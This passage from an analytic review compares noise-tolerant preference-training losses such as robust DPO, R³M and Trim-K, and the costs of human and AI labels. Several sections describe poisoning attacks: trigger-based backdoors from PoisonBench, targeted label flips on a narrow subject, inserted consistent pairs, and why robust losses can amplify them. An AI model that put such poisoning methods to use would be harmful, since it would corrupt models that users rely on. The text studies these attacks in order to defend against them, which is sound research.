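Errors are also harder to filter out when they fall mainly on hard pairs, where the two responses have similar rewards. With 40% of labels flipped, PORT's win rate was 65.9% when the flips were spread evenly across pairs and 62.5% when they fell mostly on hard ones. The win rates of SamS and Dr. DPO, which weights whole pairs, also dropped by about three points. Ordinary DPO treats all pairs alike, and its win rate did not drop.

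Using a separate model to judge the labels avoids having the trained model judge its own training data, but the separate model can make systematic errors too. Yeh and Li found that GPT-4o and the committee of reward models disagreed mostly about pairs of similar quality. When both answers were harmful, GPT-4o still had to pick one as better, so about half of these pairs stayed in the dataset. The committee's six votes were more likely to be split, so it removed more of these pairs.

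A committee of models helps less with a bias that its members share. If several of them learned from human annotators to prefer dead links, they would accept the wrong labels and flag the right ones.

Trusted labels are the only one of these sources that doesn't depend on a model's output, but they cover very little. In the earlier example of a topic with 100 pairs in a dataset of 60,000, a random sample of 50 trusted pairs has a 92% chance of including none on that topic. In that case, the perplexity method evaluates those 100 labels with a model that has been given no trusted example of a good answer on the topic.

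## Whether tolerance of errors stops a deliberate attack

A dataset of 100,000 preference pairs might include 200 about one medicine, and careful readers would agree on all 200. If an attacker flips 150 of those labels, only 0.15% of the labels in the dataset change, far fewer than annotators mislabel through ordinary carelessness, but 75% of the labels on the medicine are now wrong. If no other pairs teach the model anything about the medicine, DPO will learn a 75% preference for the worse answers.

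Knowing the overall error rate doesn't help. With ε set to the true rate of 0.0015, robust DPO raises the attacker's 75% share of the labels on the medicine by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Now suppose careless annotators have also flipped 20% of all labels at random. The better answers on the medicine then have 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 75% = 35% of the labels. Robust DPO with ε = 0.2 turns this into (35 − 20)/0.6 = 25%, which removes the effect of the careless errors but restores the attacker's 75% majority. The correction gives each wrong label more weight than ordinary DPO does and relies on a majority of correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones, but most labels on the medicine are wrong.

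Methods that discount implausible labels can do even worse. Leaving careless errors aside, training settles where the attacker's 150 labels and the 50 correct ones push equally hard. Under ordinary DPO, that happens at a 75% preference for the attacker's answers, because 150 × 0.25 = 50 × 0.75. R³M, with its cap on label weights set at 0.3, treats the correct labels as outliers and limits each one's weight to 0.3. The balance therefore moves to a 90% preference, where 150 × 0.10 = 50 × 0.30.

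This changes if the model has learned about the medicine elsewhere. If its earlier training covered which drugs are dangerous together, and the other 99,800 pairs trained it to prefer accurate answers, it may give the flipped labels a low probability from the start. R³M and similar methods would then correctly discount those labels. Their value as a defence therefore depends on how much the model has already learned about the attacker's subject.

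Pairs inserted by an attacker, such as ones that always favor one brand of laptop, are harder to catch because they agree with one another. A model trained on them soon gives their labels a high probability, and these methods treat high probability as a sign that a label is correct. Even Hölder-DPO, which removes the influence of absurd labels, would miss these because they don't appear absurd.

### What poisoned preference data has done to models

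In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 21 language models against two kinds of attack. For the first, they edited pairs amounting to 3% of HH-RLHF so that the prompt contained a trigger phrase and the preferred answer mentioned a chosen name or topic, such as Tesla or Trump. When prompts contained the trigger, the poisoned models mentioned the name or topic more often than models trained on clean data. Averaged over four names and topics, the increase ranged from less than one percentage point for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points for Qwen1.5-14B. Without the trigger, all but one of the models stayed within three points of their clean counterparts on average, so ordinary testing would probably miss the attack.

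The second attack added the trigger to 5% of the UltraFeedback pairs and swapped the two answers in each, so the label favoured the answer that was worse in one respect. With the trigger present, helpfulness fell by between 21% and 58%, depending on the model, and honesty fell by at most 12%.

Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average success of the first attack rose from 8 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 78 points for the 14-billion-parameter model, while the larger of two Yi models was slightly more resistant. The attacks also affected prompts that did not contain the exact trigger. When the poisoned prompts named the year 2024 or 2025, Llama-3-8B also became less helpful on prompts that named 2026 or 2027. A developer who blocks one trigger may therefore leave related ones active.

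Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially alter a model's behaviour. Their measurements support this less clearly than the wording suggests. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla they fit the curve

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla and $r$ the poisoned share of the dataset. The formula gives 0.06% of answers with no poisoning, 0.25% with 1% of the data poisoned and 4.5% with 3%. Each percentage point multiplies the rate by about four, but the first point achieves very little. For Trump, whom the clean model mentions more often, the corresponding formula gives about 5% of answers at a poisoning rate of 1%.

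Premise 3 calls for a test of an error-tolerant loss against such an attack, and Fu and colleagues ran one. They trained Llama-2-7B on poisoned HH-RLHF data with DPO and four alternatives, and measured how far the trigger lowered helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Loss | Attack success, helpfulness | Attack success, harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 22.7 | 30.0 |
| Robust DPO | 37.7 | 19.4 | 28.6 |
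| SLiC-HF | 37.3 | 19.6 | 28.4 |
| SimPO | 32.9 | 22.2 | 27.6 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 15.9 | 22.7 |

Robust DPO made almost no difference. Fu and colleagues describe it as more vulnerable, but it was more vulnerable only than the other three alternatives, not than DPO. The medicine example would lead us to expect this result, because the attacker supplies every label on examples that contain the trigger, and a correction for a minority of errors cannot work there.

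IPO was the most resistant of the five methods, although it was not designed to handle wrong labels. It limits how far training widens the margin between two answers, and Fu and colleagues suspect that it helps by reducing overfitting. But without the trigger, the poisoned IPO model's helpfulness differed from its clean counterpart's by 21 points, compared with 12 for DPO.

Other researchers have used poisoned feedback to plant triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests. RankPoison, an attack from 2023, works without a trigger. The attacker only flips preference labels, and the trained model then writes longer answers, which take more computation to generate.

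*DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack on models that answer questions about images. With 5% of pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded 86% of the time on one task with Qwen3-VL-8B, while the model was 97% accurate on clean inputs. The title calls this "clean preference" poisoning, which presumably means that the labels look correct, as in the laptop example.

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) poisoned the examples a model learns to imitate, rather than preference pairs. At poisoning rates of 2% to 10%, the attack succeeded 82% to 100% of the time across three text tasks. Training on the poisoned data also raised the models' benchmark scores, which would give developers a reason to use that data. A loss that tolerates wrong preference labels offers no protection against this attack, because training by imitation uses no preference labels.

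Some robustness tests could not detect a narrow attack even if it succeeded completely. *TPO* (2026), for example, describes tests in which the researchers swap the answers in 10% to 40% of training pairs and report average accuracy on clean pairs. If 0.2% of those clean pairs were about the medicine, reversing how the model rates it would lower average accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

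### How many labels an attacker has to change

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) offers some theory on the smallest attack that can work. The attacker wants DPO to produce a particular target model and can only flip labels. The paper assumes a log-linear model, as Chowdhury and colleagues did for robust DPO.

For pair $i$, let $v_i$ be the features of the labelled winner minus those of the labelled loser. The gradient of the pair's loss is $-\beta(1-p_\theta)v_i$. A flip changes it to $\beta p_\theta v_i$. The difference is

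$$\beta p_\theta v_i + \beta(1-p_\theta)v_i = \beta v_i$$

so the model's current opinion, $p_\theta$, drops out. If the model gives the labelled winner 90%, the flip replaces a push of 0.1 in the right direction with one of 0.9 in the wrong direction. If it gives the winner 50%, two pushes of 0.5 trade places. The total change is one unit either way.

Now let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the whole clean loss at the target model. Clean training would move away from the target, so the flips have to cancel $g^\dagger$, up to some tolerance $t$. Each answer's feature vector has a length of at most 1, so $v_i$ has a length of at most 2 and one flip can contribute at most $2\beta$. The number of flips $|\mathcal{F}|$ must therefore satisfy

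$$|\mathcal{F}| \ge \frac{\|g^\dagger\| - t}{2\beta}$$

The gradient is a sum over pairs, not an average, so if the target reverses the model's behaviour on every subject, $\|g^\dagger\|$ will tend to grow with the dataset, and the attacker will need a sizeable share of the labels. But if the target differs from the clean model only on the medicine, the other 99,800 pairs contribute to the gradient as they did before, and almost all of $g^\dagger$ comes from the 200 pairs on the medicine. The bound then can't be much above 200, and collecting more data on other subjects doesn't make this attack any harder.

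The bound is only a necessary condition. Yang and colleagues assume that some set of flips reaches the target. Whether such a set exists depends on the available pairs, and they note that deciding this is computationally hard in general.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, ask the same question about inserted pairs. They give the attacker a good deal of power: full knowledge of the training setup and the ability to produce answers with any desired features. For DPO, they prove that a certain number of inserted pairs is always enough, and this number grows in proportion to the size $\bar n$ of the clean dataset. They also prove that the attacker needs at least about

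$$\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\Big(\|\theta^\dagger - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\| - \sqrt{t}\,\Big)^2 - \bar n$$

pairs. Here $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the parameters of the target and the reference model, $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on moving away from the reference model, and $t$ is again a tolerance.

In this work, the number of pairs that suffices for an attack grows linearly with the dataset. Yang and colleagues cite it as showing that the number an attacker needs grows this way, but its lower bound on that number falls as clean pairs are added, because they might already favour the target. With $\lambda = 1$, a distance of 100 and a negligible tolerance, the lower bound is about 36,000 minus $\bar n$, the number of clean pairs. For a dataset of 60,000 pairs this is negative, so the result leaves open whether a handful of pairs could be enough.

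Nika and colleagues also compare DPO with training a reward model first. The further the target is from the reference model, the more inserted pairs an attack on DPO needs relative to an attack on the reward model, because DPO's penalty ties the language model directly to the reference. This comparison uses the same lower bound, so it is informative only if the target is far away or the clean dataset is small. If an attacker wants the model to recommend one brand of laptop, the target is probably not far from the reference model.

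### Trim-K

The guarantees for robust DPO and R³M apply to random or rare errors. A worst-case guarantee has to hold for every choice of labels an attacker with budget $K$ could make. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, also by Yang, Xu and Lai, presents two methods with such a guarantee, Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K.

Trim-K makes use of the fact that a flip shifts the gradient by $\beta v_i$ whatever the model currently believes. Each pair gets the score

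$$s_i = \beta\,\|v_i\|$$

which is how far a flip of that pair could move the gradient. Swapping the two answers reverses $v_i$ but doesn't alter its length. The developer can therefore compute every score before training, even on data that an attacker has already changed. Trim-K drops the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest with ordinary DPO. It makes no attempt to find out which labels are wrong. Pairs with very different answers go first, and pairs with nearly identical answers stay, since a flip of those can't do much.

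Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs but lowers the weight of the $K$ highest-scoring ones. Among these, the pair ranked $r$ gets the weight $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$, so the highest-scoring pair gets the lowest weight. Pairs below rank $K$ keep a weight of one. The method is close to Trim-K when $\tau$ is small and close to ordinary DPO when it is large.

Two errors now separate the gradient in training from the one that clean data would have given. Dropping pairs introduces a bias even if nobody has attacked the dataset, because some of the dropped labels were good. And the attacker may have flipped pairs with lower scores, which remain in the training data. Write $s_{(j)}$ for the $j$-th highest score and $N$ for the number of pairs. For any set of up to $K$ flips, the total error is at most

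$$\underbrace{\frac{K s_{(K+1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{bias from dropped pairs}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving flips}}$$

The second part contains only the highest score among the remaining pairs, so trimming limits the effect of surviving flips. But the whole Trim-K bound is never smaller than the corresponding bound for ordinary DPO. Without any defence, $K$ flips can shift the average gradient by at most $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\le K} s_{(j)}$, and that sum already appears in the first part of the Trim-K bound. If all scores are equal and $K$ is a small share of $N$, the Trim-K bound is about three times as large. The actual bias may be much smaller than its bound, because the gradients of the dropped pairs partly cancel, but confirming this requires experiments.

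A limit on the gradient error also protects small subjects poorly. The theorem converts it into a limit on how far the parameters can move by dividing it by the curvature of the loss in the direction the data constrain least. The curvature measures how strongly the data constrain the parameters. Suppose all scores are 1, $\beta$ is 1, and the medicine corresponds to a direction in feature space that only its 200 pairs involve. The curvature in that direction is then at most about 0.25 × 0.002 = 0.0005. With $K = 150$, the surviving flips contribute 0.0015 to the gradient error, which allows a shift of 3 in the reward gap. That is enough to turn an 82% preference for the better answer into an 18% one. The guarantee covers every attack with 150 flips, but it doesn't rule out one that succeeds completely on the medicine.

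### Trim-K against random and chosen flips

The researchers tested Trim-K on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences. They used a log-linear model on top of a small text encoder, which ranks given answers and doesn't write any. In each attack, 48,000 labels (30%) were wrong. The flips fell on random pairs, on the pairs with the highest scores, or on pairs that a targeted attack had selected to push the model in the opposite direction from clean training. The table gives the KL divergence from a model trained by DPO on the clean data, measured over lists of 100 candidate answers, so lower is better:

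| Method | No flips | Random | Highest-scoring | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO, regularized | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K, regularized | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K, regularized | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
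| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

The regularized versions penalize moving the parameters away from the reference model. WDPO and KLDPO are methods for handling a shift in whose preferences the data represent.

The robust DPO row is the clearest evidence against premise 3. The researchers gave the method the true flip rate of 30%. Its divergence from the clean model was the lowest of all the methods with random flips, at a quarter of ordinary DPO's, but the highest with the same number of targeted flips, at nearly four times ordinary DPO's. So the loss that best tolerates careless annotators made a deliberate attack much more damaging. Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, did almost as badly against the targeted flips. The researchers suggest that once a model fits the attacker's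 labels, the honest labels have the high loss, as in the R³M calculation for the medicine. This is one targeted attack on one simple model, but the gap is large and the mechanism is plausible.

Trim-K's best result, the fall from 0.155 to 0.018, comes from an attack that flipped exactly the 48,000 pairs Trim-K removes. Trim-K therefore removed the whole attack, and the remaining 0.018 is the harm done by dropping those pairs from a clean dataset. Against the targeted attack, Trim-K removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, discarded many good ones, and did worse than DPO with no defence.

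Regularization helped far more in that case, lowering DPO's divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K reduced it to 0.118. WDPO and KLDPO did slightly better still, but their divergence was about 0.1 in every column, including the one with no flips. A model that responds weakly to its labels is hard to mislead, but it also learns less from correct labels.

An attacker who could flip 30% of a dataset's labels would be unusually powerful, and the researchers call this setting a stress test. They also tried smaller attacks on 6,000 pairs each from Stanford Human Preferences, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, measuring divergence from the clean model over two answers instead of 100. With 30% of labels flipped, divergence was 0.071 to 0.120 for undefended DPO and 0.030 to 0.071 for regularized Trim-K. With 5% flipped, the defence left the model further from the clean one than the attack alone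 did, with a divergence of 0.024 to 0.039 for regularized Trim-K compared with 0.010 to 0.015 for DPO.

Choosing $K$ is also difficult. If the developer sets it below the real number of flips, the guarantee no longer applies, and if they set it too high, they discard more good data. The researchers flipped 20% of labels and then picked the value of $K$ that brought each method closest to the clean model on held-out pairs. A real developer couldn't do this because they would have no clean model. Only 15 of the 36 values picked were at or above the true 20%. Regularized Trim-K beat undefended DPO at every value of $K$ they tried, but those values include zero, where it trims nothing and regularization is the only defense.

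It is unclear whether any of this carries over to a full language model. When all the layers can change, the effect of flipping a pair depends on the current parameters, so the pair's score changes during training and the proof no longer applies.

### Guarantees when an attacker controls part of the data

Trim-K's theorem covers flips in a fixed set of pairs. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2024) covers an attacker who can corrupt a fixed share of the pairs in any way, including changing the answers. Its methods estimate a reward model and a range of others that the data can't rule out, then choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable reward in that range. The guaranteed limit on the shortfall in reward depends on the corrupted share, so it doesn't go to zero as the dataset grows. No method could avoid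 this, because an attacker who controls a constant share of the data can make one set of preferences look like a slightly different one.

Unlike a loss designed for randomly flipped labels, this approach assumes the attacker can choose any targets. But it measures the damage as an average over prompts. If 0.2% of prompts concern the medicine, even the worst possible answers to all of them lower the average reward by at most 0.2% of the reward range, which a guarantee with a realistic margin of error would allow.

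Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, deal with corrupted labels alongside two other problems. Overoptimization happens when training finds answers that the learned reward overrates, often because they are unlike anything in the data. Verbosity is the tendency of preference training to produce long answers. For corruption, Chen and colleagues use the same penalized disturbances as R³M. For overoptimization, they add a pessimistic term that lowers the estimated reward of answers that are rare under a chosen baseline. In the DPO version, this term is

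$$-\beta\,\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\eta$ sets its strength and $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the baseline. It penalizes the model for moving probability away from the baseline's answers. A third term subtracts a small amount of reward for every token.

Chen and colleagues prove that their error rates match the best known for clean data. This is possible if the total disturbance stays small as the dataset grows, but not if an attacker controls a constant share of the data. The additional terms could still help against particular attacks. For example, a penalty on length works against RankPoison even if the method identifies none of the flipped labels. The pessimistic term is less promising against inserted pairs, because the baseline includes the attacker's answers if it represents the training data.

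### Which attacks each kind of tolerance covers

The methods differ in what they assume about the attacker:

| Kind of tolerance | Attacks it covers | Attacks it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for a known flip rate (conservative and robust DPO) | Flips spread at random | Flips concentrated on a subject, inserted pairs, triggers |
| Discounting implausible labels (FA-DPO, R³M, Hölder-DPO) | Flips that contradict what the model has learned elsewhere | Flips that form a majority on an unfamiliar subject, consistent inserted pairs |
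| Reliability of annotators (RE-PO) | Annotators who mislabel much of their work | Annotators who mislabel one subject and are honest otherwise |
| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K | Any $K$ flips, within a limit on the overall shift | Reversal of a small subject, inserted pairs |
| Methods for a corrupted share of the data (Mandal and colleagues) | Any corruption up to that share, within a limit on average reward | Reversal of a small subject |

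An annotator who labels 1,000 pairs and flips only the 50 that concern the medicine is still right 95% of the time. RE-PO would therefore rate the annotator as highly reliable and give nearly full weight to the 50 false labels until the model had learned otherwise from other annotators.

Triggers are the least tested case. The comparison by Fu and colleagues appears to be the only direct test of a noise-robust loss against them, and it covers robust DPO but none of the methods that judge individual labels. Those methods might do better early in training, while the model still rates the attacker's answers as implausible. But if all the pairs with the trigger favor the same behavior, the model can readily learn the pattern.

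Checking a few labels on every subject would catch the attack on the medicine more reliably than any of these losses. Suppose the 100,000 pairs cover 500 subjects, with 200 pairs each, careless annotators flip 20% of labels, and experts check ten pairs per subject. On the medicine, where 65% of the labels are wrong, the experts would find five or more errors about 90% of the time. By chance, they would also find that many on about 16 of the 499 other subjects, which they could then check more closely. The first round of checks would take 5,000 expert labels, or 5% of the dataset. It would still miss the laptop pairs, whose labels are right, and any trigger that the developer doesn't think to treat as a subject.

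## How much money tolerance of errors can save

100,000 human preference labels cost $130,000 at $1.30 each. An AI model can write and label that many pairs for $1,000 to $2,000, so a developer could accept many more wrong labels and still save money, as premise 4 says. The savings depend on how many extra labels the errors make necessary, and on whether extra labels help at all.

### What a label costs

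Banerjee and colleagues estimated the $1.30 figure from a 2022 Anthropic project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. The project paid the workers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 samples, or roughly $1.30 to $1.55 each. Provoking a model takes more work than choosing between two finished answers, so the estimate may be high for plain labelling. But it covers only the workers' pay, not recruitment, software or quality checks.

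*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost lower, at $0.10 to $0.70 per human-labelled pair. The paper describes a set of reward models built at the company Skywork AI. Fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair. Another team might not be able to match these prices, because some of the paper's authors also labelled pairs without pay and AI models had pre-checked many of the pairs.

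Banerjee and colleagues calculate that a pair that AI models both wrote and labelled costs $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries, at the rates that the cloud provider Groq published in July 2026. Judging accounts for almost all of the cost. For helpfulness, the model that wrote the conversations cost about $16 in total, and the model that judged them cost about $1,050.

None of these prices is for specialists of the kind that HelpSteer3-Preference used for science and code, who presumably cost a good deal more.

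### The break-even price

As Chowdhury and colleagues showed for robust DPO, training on labels with a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as training on clean ones. If a perfect label costs $c_0$, a label with errors is therefore the better buy only if its price $c_\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$c_\varepsilon < (1-2\varepsilon)^2\,c_0$$

The right side is the break-even price. The last column assumes that a perfect label costs $1.30:

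| Flip rate | Labels needed for each perfect one | Break-even price, as a share of the perfect label's | Break-even price in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 64% | 0.83 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 36% | 0.47 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 16% | 0.21 |
| 40% | 25 | 4% | 0.05 |

Less accurate labels save money only if their price falls much faster than their accuracy. Half price is still too much to pay for a worker who is right 80% of the time.

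In practice, expensive labels have errors too, so the comparison is between two values of $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. If careful annotators are wrong 10% of the time and hurried ones 25%, a hurried label is worth 0.25/0.64, or 39%, of a careful one. When a careful label costs $0.70, a hurried one must cost less than $0.27 to save money.

These figures compare theoretical bounds, and nobody has measured such a saving. A real model might need more or fewer labels than the bounds suggest. The formula also assumes random flips and a known flip rate. Having experts check 400 pairs to estimate that rate would cost $520 at $1.30 each. The developer also has to pay for training on the extra pairs.

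Finally, the formula treats the pairs themselves as free. If it costs $u$ to obtain a prompt and two answers, the condition becomes

$$u + c_\varepsilon < (1-2\varepsilon)^2\,(u + c_0)$$

At a flip rate of 20%, noisy labels can't save money once $u$, the cost of producing a pair before it is labeled, exceeds 56% of the price of a perfect label, even if the annotators work for free. When a model writes both answers to an existing prompt, $u$ is a fraction of a cent and hardly matters. It matters more for data like HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers hold a conversation to produce each pair.

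### One label each or three votes

A developer who can afford 30,000 labels can label 30,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs three times. If each label is wrong 20% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three is wrong with probability $0.2^3 + 3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8$, or 10.4%.

That is a big improvement, but it costs too much. By the same formula, a pair with one vote carries 36% as much information as a clean pair, and a pair with a three-vote majority carries 63%. Three pairs with one vote each carry 108% between them, for the same number of votes. Majority voting pays only if the pairs themselves are expensive:

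| Error rate of one vote | Error rate of a majority of three | Three votes pay if a pair costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 4.1 labels |
| 20% | 10.4% | 1.7 labels |
| 30% | 21.6% | 1.0 label |
| 40% | 35.2% | 0.7 labels |

A developer can spend less on votes by buying the third only when the first two disagree. The majority is the same, but at a 20% error rate it takes an average of 2.32 votes instead of three. Voting then saves money when a pair costs more than about 80% of the price of a label.

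Crowdsourcing researchers have debated this choice since well before language models. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) simulated annotators with a fixed error rate on 12 classification datasets and trained decision trees on the labels. They found that repeated labelling had a considerable advantage if examples cost anything to obtain, and was sometimes better even when examples were free, which the formula rules out.

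Sheng and colleagues explain this by the shape of the learning curve. A model's accuracy rises with the number of examples, then flattens at a level that depends on the quality of the labels. Once the curve is flat, another thousand noisy examples add little. Taking the majority of three votes from annotators who are each right 70% of the time raises label accuracy to 78%, which moves the model to a higher curve. They also found that choosing which examples to relabel generally helped.

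Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) prove in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times if the workers' quality is above a threshold. Their experiments on image datasets support this when unlabelled images are nearly free. Like RE-PO, their training method estimates each worker's reliability from how often the worker disagrees with the model, so it can identify careless workers without a second label on any image. The method needs each worker to label many images, and it assumes that every image has one true label, which doesn't hold for preference pairs on which careful readers split 70 to 30.

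Preference pairs are cheap to generate, so one label per pair usually looks like a better buy than several. Banerjee and colleagues had their AI judge vote 32 times on every pair. On the helpfulness pairs, a single vote matched the final majority 92% of the time, so the other 31 votes changed only about 8% of the labels. One vote would have cost about a twentieth of a cent per pair instead of a cent. The extra votes removed some randomness and the effect of the order in which the judge saw the answers, but they can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

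### What a fixed budget bought

Banerjee and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of cheap and expensive preference data. For three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B), they spent as much on human pairs as on synthetic pairs.

For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote either conversations, in the role of a randomly chosen persona, or Reddit-style posts to summarise. It then produced two candidate answers, and a 32-billion-parameter model picked the better one. The human pairs came from HelpSteer3-Preference, Stanford Human Preferences, HH-RLHF and TL;DR. The researchers priced each human pair at $1.30, regardless of how the original teams had collected it.

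The researchers first trained each base model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained it with ordinary DPO. A third AI model judged the trained model's responses to 2,048 test prompts against the preferred answers in HH-RLHF or TL;DR. The researchers ran every setting twice.

The budgets ranged from $100 to $1,000, plus a separate $13,000 budget for human data only. For helpfulness, $100 buys 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic ones, and $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

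Synthetic data brought high win rates for $200 to $400, after which the win rates levelled off. On helpfulness, two of the models gained little from further spending, and Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. The share of Olmo's answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5% at the same time, and the researchers suggest using this share as a cheap warning sign.

With up to $1,000 of human data from HelpSteer3-Preference, the models stayed close to where they had started. On helpfulness, human data became competitive only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summaries, it didn't match synthetic data at any budget. Llama reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with synthetic data. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% untrained to 20% with 230 human pairs, and it needed about 6,000 pairs, or $7,800,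 to return to its starting level.

Results also varied a good deal between human sources. Models trained on Stanford Human Preferences, where the labels come from Reddit scores, did worse than their untrained versions. Even when the data was restricted to better-suited forums and clearer score differences, models trained on it did worse than those trained on HelpSteer3-Preference.

Mixing the two kinds of data did not help either. The researchers spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. Almost every mixture did worse than the better of the two pure sources, and some did worse than both. When Llama was trained on a mixture, its summaries won 52% to 56% of comparisons, less than with human data alone. Even when 99% of the money went to human data, there were about 1.3 synthetic helpfulness pairs for every human one, because synthetic pairs cost so little.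 The experiment didn't cover a mostly human dataset with a few synthetic pairs, or a synthetic dataset with human labels where the AI judge is weakest.

This gives premise 4 only limited support. The results at low budgets are weak evidence about label quality, since 76 examples are hardly enough to teach a base model to hold a conversation, whoever labelled them. The synthetic pairs also contain different prompts and answers, written by a model that had already learned to act as an assistant. The base models imitated those answers before DPO began, so some of the early gain probably came from imitation. To isolate the effect of the labels, people and an AI judge would have to label the same pairs.

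The size of the gap also depends on the assumed price per human pair. The researchers tried prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and reached the same conclusions. At $0.10, the lowest price Liu and colleagues give, the 10,000 human pairs would have cost $1,000. That is still three to five times the cost of the synthetic data, compared with 30 to 65 times at the higher prices.

### Why more cheap labels stopped helping

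At a price ratio of about 130 to 1, AI labels are the better buy under the break-even formula until about 45% of them are wrong. The formula also implies that every additional dollar buys as much information as the last, so a developer who relied on it would hire no human annotators at any error rate below that. If 20% of the synthetic labels were wrong at random, the 98,000 pairs that $1,000 buys would be worth about 35,000 perfect ones. The same money would buy 769 human-labelled pairs.

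In the experiment, increasing spending from $400 to $1,000 added almost 60,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs but brought little or no improvement. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the plateau to the quality of the data. One small model wrote every example and one judge labelled them all, so later pairs probably added less and less new information. The generator often reused a few templates regardless of its assigned persona, and the researchers discarded roughly half of the raw conversations and posts for repetition, length and similar faults.

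Shared errors have the same effect. If the judge consistently favors confident answers, the trained model will learn this bias as a real preference, however many labels the developer buys. The judge's 92% agreement with itself can't reveal such a bias. The researchers compared human annotators only with the judge that scored the trained models, not with the one that labeled the training data, so the error rate of the synthetic labels is unknown.

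Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, prove something similar in a statistical setting. A researcher wants to estimate a quantity, such as how strongly hedging goes with politeness in online requests, and has free but biased guesses from two AI models. For a price of 1, a person says which guess is closer to the truth. For a higher price $\rho$, the researcher gets the true value as well. With a budget $B$, the numbers of true values and comparisons must satisfy

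$$\rho\, n_{\text{true}} + n_{\text{comparison}} \le B$$

Dong and colleagues show that without a meaningful share of true values, the estimate doesn't converge on the right answer, however many comparisons the researcher buys. More comparisons are worth buying only if the information they add justifies their price. The theorem is about statistical estimates and doesn't directly apply to training a language model. But the flat curves suggest a similar pattern, in which a budget spent entirely on cheap labels can reach a limit that only better labels remove.

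That limit depends on the models. Banerjee and colleagues used only small open models and expect that a stronger generator or judge could raise the plateau or make it cheaper to reach.

### A small set that people checked carefully

Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million cheap preference pairs from public datasets. More than 99% of the pairs had prompts or answers written by AI models. In a test on an early version of the collection, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting set did not improve the reward model.

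What helped was a procedure in two stages. The first has eight rounds:

1. People label a small set of pairs, following detailed guidelines.
2. The researchers train a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and test it on the human-labelled set.
3. They search the unchecked data for pairs that resemble the ones the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
4. Several AI models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

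Step 3 adds up to eight similar pairs for each pair that the reward model ranks wrongly, but only one for a pair that it ranks correctly with 90% confidence. In the second stage, reward models filter the remaining millions of pairs without further human work, and AI models relabel some of the doubtful ones.

In the first round, filtering new pairs with human annotators raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 points for filtering with AI models alone. After eight rounds, the full procedure had reached a score of 83, while a version without human guidance had levelled off at 74 to 75.

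How the annotators worked mattered as much as their being human. The score rose by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt would need, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and AI assistants. The three groups of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points anyway, so the 0.4 may be chance. This counts against premise 4, since the quick human labels, presumably the cheapest, were hardly better than the AI ones.

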